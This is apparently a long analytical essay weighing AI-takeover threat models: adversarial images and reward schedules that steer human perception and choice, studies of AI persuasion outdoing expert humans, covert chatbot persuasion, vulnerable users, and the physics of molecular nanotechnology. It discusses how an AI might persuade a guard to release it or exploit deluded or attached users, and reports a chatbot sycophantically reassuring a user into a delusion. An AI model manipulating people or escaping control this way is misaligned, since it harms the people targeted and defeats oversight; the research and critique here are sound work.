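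The four classifiers' scores were bound to average about 50 per cent, because anyone who disagreed with one classifier in a pair had to agree with the other. The experiment shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to human vision than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. An attacker who searches such a model for weaknesses will therefore often find ones that people don't share. Individual people may also have weaknesses that others don't share, but Reznik and colleagues note that experimenters can't easily target a single observer to find out.

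There is less evidence about sound. Reznik's team cites a 2026 study by Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere as evidence that robust models also match human hearing better. Sounds found by searching for ones that mislead such a model might therefore mislead people too, but a good model of hearing is only a first step toward steering a listener.

### Driving chosen neurons

In animals, researchers can measure what an image does inside the brain. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a neural network model of primate vision to design images that pushed chosen sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, beyond their natural levels of activity. The images could also control several sites fairly independently. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) instead used neurons' responses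 to guide the search. An image-generating network produced pictures for an alert macaque, a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the ones that made a neuron fire most, and the cycle repeated. The final images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural photographs did.

Those images looked artificial, but by 2025 researchers could get strong effects from ordinary photographs with nearly invisible changes. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in three macaques. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to natural photographs, typically more than 10,000 of them. They fitted a model overnight, and the next day they showed the monkey new photographs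 altered using the model. In response, one site that normally registered between 54 and 294 impulses a second averaged 514. Across the main experiments, the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects on the other recorded sites. The team also produced a pattern of activity that spelled "MIT" when plotted.

This is probably the best evidence that a detailed model of a brain lets an outsider control part of it through the eyes, but it required implanting electrodes in the monkeys and fitting the model to each animal's own recordings. According to the model, no fixed pattern would work on every photograph, so each picture needed its own alteration. The inferior temporal cortex has roughly 10 million neurons, and the experiments targeted about ten sites at a time. The researchers did not test whether the monkeys behaved any differently.

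There is some reason to think they might not have. The researchers themselves suggest that if a change people can hardly see has a huge effect on these neurons, many different patterns of activity may go with the same perception. What a given neuron stands for is also hard to say. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a single visual neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, so making it fire does not put any particular idea into the animal's head.

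Work on human brains is at an earlier stage. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested tiny alterations on models fitted to human brain scans and described the effects on real brain responses as unknown.

### Steering choices with rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to controlling what people do, without using special images. They fitted a neural network to records of 484 people playing a simple game, trained a program to manipulate that network, and then tested the program on 157 new players. In each round a player picked the left or right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The program decided before each pick which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. It still got people to choose its target side 70 per cent of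 the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had picked both sides equally.

It did this mainly through timing. The program rewarded the target side early on, until the player had settled into choosing it, then used up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that side. In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, a program raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials, although it could not see how the individual was responding. In a third task, people invested money with a program that decided how much to repay. The program repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round, as a human swindler might.

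Against simulated human players, a program trained on human data got its target choice 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a program trained against a standard learning algorithm. Training on human data made the program much better at steering the players. This supports the proponents of brain hacking, because a superintelligence might know far more about how people learn than anyone does now. But these programs controlled every reward in a tiny artificial world, and the players in the first game had no reason to care which square they chose except for the cents they could earn. The players were also following their interests as they understood them, so this was manipulation rather than a sensory exploit.

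### From a shifted guess to a chosen act

Proponents can fairly treat the image experiments as lower bounds on how strongly images can affect perception. Gaziv and colleagues said this of their 2023 results, because they had searched with an imperfect model of human vision and a better one should find stronger effects. But an attacker would need several other things to hack a brain, and improving the cat-and-dog experiments would not supply them.

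The effect would have to change what a person wants or decides as well as what they perceive. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him look more or less trustworthy. Five years later Veerabadran and colleagues still described this as an open question. The researchers in the 2025 monkey study suggest that altered images might one day influence the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, or the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, but they call this speculative.

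An attacker outside the laboratory would also have no electrodes. It might see the person's face through a camera or count their clicks, but it would have to guess at the brain activity it couldn't measure. It would need control of a screen or a pair of augmented-reality glasses, and would have to alter each picture just before the person looked at it. The effect would also have to last. The monkey experiments measured activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whereas a person unlocking a door for an AI would have to keep cooperating for minutes, with many chances to reconsider.

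Suppose an act takes ten separate two-way choices, and the attacker has to steer each one. If each choice goes the attacker's way 52 per cent of the time, all ten will do so about 0.14 per cent of the time, compared with 0.10 per cent by chance. At the 70 per cent that Dezfouli's program achieved, the figure is only 2.8 per cent. This calculation can understate the attacker's chances, because people who have decided to do something work out the steps for themselves, so the attacker might need to change only one decision. But a decision to let an AI out of its computer depends on the person's beliefs and desires, which none of the image experiments changed.

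## How strongly AI systems change people's minds in conversation

Conversation can change what people believe and want, which altered pictures and other sensory exploits have not been shown to do. Today's AI systems shift opinions more than champion debaters do in typed conversations about politics. But these shifts are averages over many people, most of the effect fades within months, and the people in the experiments had little reason to resist persuasion.

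### What a persuasion effect measures

Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign each person at random either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control conversation on a neutral subject, and ask again afterwards. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages:

effect = (mean agreement after persuasion) − (mean agreement in the control group)

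If the persuaded group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in ten could have gone from total disagreement to total agreement while nobody else moved. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who needs to persuade a particular person.

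Moving a slider on a survey also takes almost no effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly more demanding action, signing a petition, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. British adults talked with AI models for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

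The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this alone is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. But opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI trying to persuade a guard to release it would usually have to change his mind and also get him to act, and releasing it would be a much bigger step than giving an email address.

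### From level with amateurs to ahead of champions

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4 in several short rounds, without telling them which. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, its odds of moving that person towards its side were about 80 per cent higher than a human's. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent probability to about 64 per cent. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

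The human debaters had no particular reason to try hard, but in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human persuaders could earn a bonus for steering quiz-takers towards an answer, which was sometimes wrong. People followed the AI's suggestion about 68 per cent of the time and the human's about 60 per cent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, though results varied a lot with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

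Newer models have done better against humans. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four leading models from mid-2025 all changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The comparison was rather unequal, since the video lasted at most a minute and the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words.

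The best comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sought out skilled human persuaders and gave them reasons to try hard. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters picked the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research on them.

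| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, shifted opinions by about 13 points. Among people who started out opposed, 48 per cent supported the statement after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was as large as the AI average.

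In a final experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. Claude's lead was large, but the stakes were small, and few people would strongly resist giving up 21 pence.

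So by mid-2026 AI had become more persuasive than expert humans in short typed conversations with strangers. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might have done better than debaters, and so might people the audience already knew and trusted. Nobody has run a comparable contest face to face.

### Volume of claims

The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they said more. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only about 1 point, which could have been chance.

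When the researchers then slowed the AI down and made it write replies as short as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 a conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of such claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. At human speed and length, these systems were only as persuasive as an expert. A superhuman manipulator should be able to choose better words, but this result gives no evidence that current systems do.

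*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), had already pointed towards volume. It is a much larger project, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and it compares the things people expected to make AI more persuasive:

- **Model size.** Increasing the computation used to train a model tenfold added about 1.6 points.
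- **Later training.** Developers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in this later stage were 3.5 points apart, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.
- **Instructions.** Telling models to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.
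- **Personalisation.** Giving models information about the person they were talking to added about 0.4 points on average, and never as much as 1 point.

The team also trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would shift the listener most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. An attacker could therefore get current levels of persuasive ability cheaply, without a leading laboratory's best system.

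The claim about brain hacking depends on an attacker exploiting what it knows about a particular listener, so the small benefit from personalisation is some evidence against it. Salvi's debates seemed to show a larger benefit, but the later experiments were much bigger and tried several methods of personalisation. Even so, the models usually had only a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and some demographic details, which is very little compared with ten years of private messages. The models may also have been poor at using this information. The experiments show that this kind of targeting does little today, but they didn't test what a system much better at understanding people could do with far more information about them.

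### Accuracy

The AI systems tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people.

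In the 2026 contest against experts, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models that were told to argue for or against the theory, and were allowed to lie, could substantially raise or lower belief in it. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction undid the effect of arguing for it. Instructing the model to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction protects people only if the model follows it, so it would not help against a superintelligence trying to deceive them.

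Elections are a harder test because voters have usually already heard a lot about the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Facts and evidence again worked better than talk about personality, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries (Nature Asia, 2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the warning didn't fully protect them.

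### How long the effect lasts, and how often it happens

Much of the effect wears off. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and the large 2025 project found that between 36 and 42 per cent did. In the contest against experts, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, when participants answered the same questions again 5 to 10 months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered the donors another £1 after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation with Claude made no measurable difference to how much they gave.

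The fading of the effect is a problem for an attacker who needs lasting obedience, but not for one who only needs somebody to open a door in the next ten minutes. An attacker who needs lasting obedience could keep talking to the person, but nobody has measured whether repeated open persuasion strengthens the effect, only maintains it, or starts to annoy people.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated, hidden persuasion. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks so that they would get used to it and trust it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the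 end, some of those who had used the normal version had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers differ), and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the survey had been a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have moved about 1 per cent of people to the chatbot's side and the open conversation about 21 per cent.

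Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Forty per cent of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that was easy to bring up and added features to encourage talk about the economy. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who had more conversations with the secretly instructed chatbot didn't change their views more.

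Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A more forceful campaign would presumably have changed their views more but been noticed sooner. An AI trying to influence its users covertly would face the same trade-off, though a more capable one might handle it better than a chatbot given a paragraph of instructions.

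In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to these systems for some time, yet no large effects have been seen outside experiments. This is only moderate evidence against large effects, because rival campaigns might partly cancel each other out and a successful covert operation would be hard to spot. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving would be useful to a political party, but it would not give the party a new kind of power.

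### Delusion and dependence

Short experiments can't show what happens when a person chooses to talk to a chatbot every day for weeks. Some people have come to serious harm. In 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto with no history of mental illness, who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began to give up the belief when he described the idea to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

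Brooks brought a hopeful idea to the chatbot, the chatbot agreed with it, and each encouraged the other to go further. Nobody had chosen that belief for him. The engineer who decided that Google's LaMDA was sentient seems to have had a similar experience. These cases show that text alone can lead an apparently healthy adult far from reality, which many people would have doubted.

The companies' own figures suggest that such episodes affect a small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't measure how many of these people the chatbot had harmed. Psychosis is common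 enough that any group of 800 million people would include many cases, and some of those people would mention their delusions to a chatbot if they were using one.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a related analysis that used software to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations. Roughly 1 in 1,300 were classified as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, typically because Claude had confirmed some grand or unprovable theory. Roughly 1 in 6,000 were classified as having severe potential to lead users to act against their own values. The users often asked for this treatment and tended to rate the conversations favourably at the time. Because the software assessed transcripts, the analysis doesn't establish what the users went on to believe or do.

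In a 2025 experiment on dependence, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

Even if AI systems can harm only a few susceptible people, that would matter if an attacker could use anybody. Suppose an AI wants help from any one of 1,000 people who can reach its servers, and that they resemble ChatGPT's users. The chance that at least one of them shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent. If the AI needs one particular person, the chance is 0.07 per cent. Even in the first case, the AI would have to notice which person it was and get them to do a specific task competently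 while confused. Someone in a manic episode may also not be discreet enough for the job. Strong attachment is probably more useful to an attacker than delusion, since a person who loves a chatbot can still follow instructions and keep a secret.

### Is there a ceiling?

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that Tadepalli quotes. He was right, or nearly right, if the standard is a contest against debaters. People disagree about whether those results are close to the limit of how much a conversation can change someone's mind.

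There are good reasons to expect diminishing returns in persuasion as models become more capable. The 2025 project estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A year later, much more capable models shifted opinion by about 13 points in the contest against experts. The issues and methods differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But AI improved enormously at mathematics and programming over the same period, and it doesn't seem to have made similar gains in persuasion.

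Reading speed also limits how many claims an AI can make in a conversation. At 294 words a reply, six exchanges come to about 1,800 words, or around seven minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the person needs some of that time to think and type. An AI therefore couldn't much more than double its output without making the conversation longer. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 made it 4.2 points less persuasive. If each doubling of the number of claims has the same effect, which roughly fits the data, one more doubling would add between 2 and 3 points.

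This limit applies only to the one method that the researchers told the models to use. The experiments didn't let an AI spend months befriending somebody, offer a large bribe, threaten to reveal a secret, imitate a relative's voice or work on the target's friends. Nobody had trained the models on thousands of long relationships and rewarded them for what people eventually did, either. Selecting the best of a dozen replies is a crude substitute for such training, and it was enough to raise a small model's effect by half. Two versions of the same model could also differ by 3.5 points because of changes made for reasons other than persuasion, so nobody can be very confident about what a determined effort would achieve.

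In *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026), Damon Binder argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. He thinks it is misleading to picture persuasion as a dark art. A very capable AI could be far better than any human at finding bargains that benefit both sides. Binder treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on what such a system could do, and expects even that to be well beyond human ability.

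Making people good offers is probably the most convincing route to great influence, because it doesn't depend on a hidden flaw in the brain. It also isn't brain hacking, since people who accept a good offer are using their own judgement. It wouldn't work on someone who would accept no offer, such as a guard who believes that releasing the system would kill his children. To get past him, an AI would have to change or falsify that belief. The difference between bargaining and brain hacking may be of little comfort if enough other people would accept a fair offer.

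Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, expects AI to become more persuasive than Binder's argument alone would suggest. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), he defines persuasion broadly enough to include deception, building relationships and inventing new ideologies, and he thinks present systems probably don't match professionals at persuasion in this broad sense outside the laboratory. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he argues that AI is reasonably likely to become much more persuasive than the best humans in the near future, and that this ability matters in many of the earliest ways AI might take power.

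The two sides expect different results from stronger models. If the trend from the 2025 project continues, a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as that year's best model would shift opinions by about 3 points more in a short conversation. Velez and his co-authors expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on subjects where people's views are more settled than on basic income. Those who think AI persuasion is not near its limit expect the large gains to come from better training, longer relationships and control over more of what a person sees and hears, and they would not be surprised if the effect of a fourteen-minute chat hardly changed.

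The most informative test would recruit people who have firmly decided not to do something, give them a serious reason to hold out, and let the AI talk to each of them over several weeks. The AI-box games met at most the first condition, and a human played the AI. Ethics committees probably wouldn't approve a realistic version in which the AI tries to get security staff to betray their employer. A weaker version, in which people lose a few hundred pounds if they give in, seems feasible. If much stronger models still failed against nearly everyone in such a trial, that would be real evidence of a limit on AI persuasion. Existing experiments can't provide that evidence because participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

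## Whether molecular nanotechnology is physically possible

Unlike proponents of brain hacking, proponents of molecular nanotechnology can point to a working example, since every living cell contains machines that build molecules to order. The dispute is about how far engineers could improve on cells, and especially whether they could build such machines out of something as hard as diamond.

### Drexler's proposal

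In 1981 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed building complex objects by mechanically holding reactive molecules in position, and he made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He contrasted bulk technology, from flint tools to silicon chips, in which people handle atoms in huge numbers, with molecular technology, in which they would handle atoms individually. The central device was the assembler. In *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, quotes his expectation that assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". An enthusiast writing in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* predicted materials so strong for their weight that a Cadillac might weigh 100 pounds.

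Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) works through the physics of molecular nanotechnology. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds at chosen places by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. Chemists usually let molecules collide at random and steer the result by choosing the ingredients, solvent and temperature. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule on the tip of an arm, presses it against one spot on the workpiece and pulls away, leaving a few atoms behind.

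A single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of anything, according to Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003). Drexler's factory design avoids this problem by having vast numbers of machines work at once. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the process. Small organic molecules enter in a solution, and sorting devices pick out the ones the factory needs. Belts carry these past fixed tools that build them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms then join the blocks into bigger blocks, and larger arms join those, through ten stages in all. The factory would make a one-kilogram product about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour. Since the factory would also weigh about a kilogram, it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

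A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so building it in an hour would take about 14 million billion devices, each placing a million atoms a second. Drexler's simplest assembler, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, would be only 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, so that many devices would fit in a matchbox.

Heat keeps every part of so small a machine shaking, so the parts have to be stiff. If the arm resists being pushed out of place with stiffness κ, the typical error in the position of its tip is

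σ = √(*kT* / κ)

where *kT* is the thermal energy, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives an error of 0.02 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. An arm a hundred times floppier would typically miss by 0.2 nanometres and would often hit the wrong atom. Suppose that neighbouring sites are 0.25 nanometres apart, roughly their spacing on a diamond surface, and that the wrong reaction happens whenever the tip strays more than halfway to the next site. With the stiffer arm, that would happen about once in a billion attempts.

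Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, and that he expected mature systems to make only one in 10¹⁵. Even at the better rate, a kilogram of diamond would contain about 50 billion errors if each atom took one operation. The factory would therefore need spare machinery to take over when a part fails, which Drexler's design provides for.

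### The argument from biology

Cells already do a version of this. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in whatever order a strand of messenger RNA specifies. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some of these proteins go on to make other materials, such as bone and wood. Algae, Yudkowsky's example of a self-copying factory, rely on ribosomes too. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two hours.

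The next step is to argue that evolution found these machines by a poor method of search. If a mutation gives its carriers a small advantage *s* in a population of *N*, it takes roughly

2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations to spread to everyone. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, and the mutation has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. (For a population of a million, Yudkowsky and Soares give 2,763 generations. Their formula gives about 921, and they seem to have put in an advantage of 1 per cent by mistake, but their point survives the slip.)

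Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination. If a tenth of a population carries each of five genes, and the genes are useful only together, about one organism in 100,000 will have all five. This may be why freely turning wheels have evolved only three times, by Yudkowsky and Soares's count, each time as part of a molecular motor. An engineer can design a whole arm for placing atoms, but they argue that evolution would face the same obstacle in producing one, since half an arm is useless.

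Yudkowsky and Soares describe an artificial red blood cell, designed by Robert Freitas in 1998, as an example of what evolution may have missed. It is a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum, a thousandth of a millimetre across, and Freitas calculated that it could withstand a pressure of 100,000 atmospheres. At a cautious 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail, but they don't think this would show that natural blood cells are close to the best possible.

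I find no good reason to doubt the general conclusion.

Evolution leaves good designs unexplored, and engineers have beaten it at many particular tasks, but this is weak evidence that any one unexplored design would work. Aeroplanes carry far more than birds and fly much faster, but they can't find their own fuel, repair themselves or reproduce. A molecular factory would have to build things better than cells do and also copy itself as well as they do. Ribosomes are also less general than the comparison with a factory suggests, because their instructions only set the order of amino acids and can't make them deposit a material such as silicon.

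### How strong the bonds are

Yudkowsky and Soares think the materials life is made from also held evolution back. Covalent bonds, such as those between the carbon atoms in diamond, hold atoms together tightly through shared electrons. Much weaker attractions hold a protein in its folded shape. Yudkowsky and Soares give the energies in attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules), which can be divided by *kT*, a measure of thermal energy, to compare them with the jostling of heat at room temperature.

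| Bond or force | Energy (attojoules) | Multiple of *kT* |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon bond | about 0.5 | about 120 |
| Sulphur–sulphur bond in hair and nails | about 0.4 | about 100 |
| Strongest of the forces that fold a protein | about 0.05 | about 12 |
| Weaker folding forces | 0.0005 to 0.005 | about 0.1 to 1 |

A tenfold difference in bond energy makes a much larger difference to how long a bond lasts. As a rough rule, heat alone breaks a bond of energy *E* about 10¹³ × e^(−*E*/*kT*) times a second. A single attraction of 0.05 attojoules would break about 50 million times a second, whereas a carbon–carbon bond would last longer than the age of the universe. A protein keeps its shape because hundreds of weak attractions act together. When one breaks, the others hold the pieces close enough for it to form again.

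Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution uses weak attractions because they make proteins easy to modify. A random mutation often produces a protein that does nearly the same job slightly better. In a structure full of strong bonds, a random change would less often produce anything useful.

Yudkowsky has at times put the point more crudely, saying that "static cling" holds proteins together and that a superintelligence might build "covalently bonded equivalents" of biology. *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* objects that biology is already covalently bonded. Covalent bonds run the length of every protein chain, and bonds between sulphur atoms often link one part of the chain to another. Moderate heat can unfold a protein without breaking the chain, and some proteins refold when they cool. Yudkowsky replied that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so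 steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape.

The critic is right about the chemistry, and Yudkowsky and Soares do mention the sulphur bonds in a footnote. Yudkowsky is right that a diamond blade cuts skin. But a material that depends on weak bonds can still be strong. Spider silk is a protein that depends heavily on them, yet weight for weight it is stronger than most steel, because many of these bonds share the load. Some molecular machines also need flexibility more than strength. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, often work by changing shape around the molecules they hold, which a block of diamond can't do. The comparison of bonds shows that much tougher materials than protein exist, but not whether anyone could make a complete working machine from them.

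### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Freitas and Merkle quote him as writing in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He imagined an assembler using tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers (the "fat fingers" problem), and the atoms they carried would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

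Drexler answered in an open letter, and his exchange with Smalley appeared in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He said he had never proposed assemblers with fingers. He argued that an assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and would not need to control each atom separately because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours.

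This answers the fingers objection fairly well, and Smalley changed his argument. He wrote that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, so they can't make steel, silicon or anything else that chemists can't produce in water. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms, rather than solvents and random motion, would bring molecules together, and other chemical groups near the reaction could imitate the helpful effects of a solvent.

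Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Chemists already grow diamond from hot gas and carry out many controlled reactions in liquids other than water. In a 2004 letter that the Foresight Institute reprinted in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion but of none willing to endorse the argument about water.

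Smalley made a better point in his last letter, which was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but often the wrong one. For the intended reaction, the atoms have to move along a particular path through many possible arrangements. Drexler had said that engineers could choose other conditions or another product when a reaction went wrong. Smalley answered that the reactions that work reliably might make "a very, very short list".

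But a short list of reactions might be enough. Phoenix thinks a few reliable ones would suffice to build solid diamond, and Merkle has described a larger set on paper that would also recharge the tools. A self-copying factory needs a closed set of reactions, one that can make every part of the factory, including the tips that carry out the reactions. Neither man showed whether such a set exists. Laboratory work with single atoms bears on this question more directly than their letters do.

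### Heat, friction and leaks

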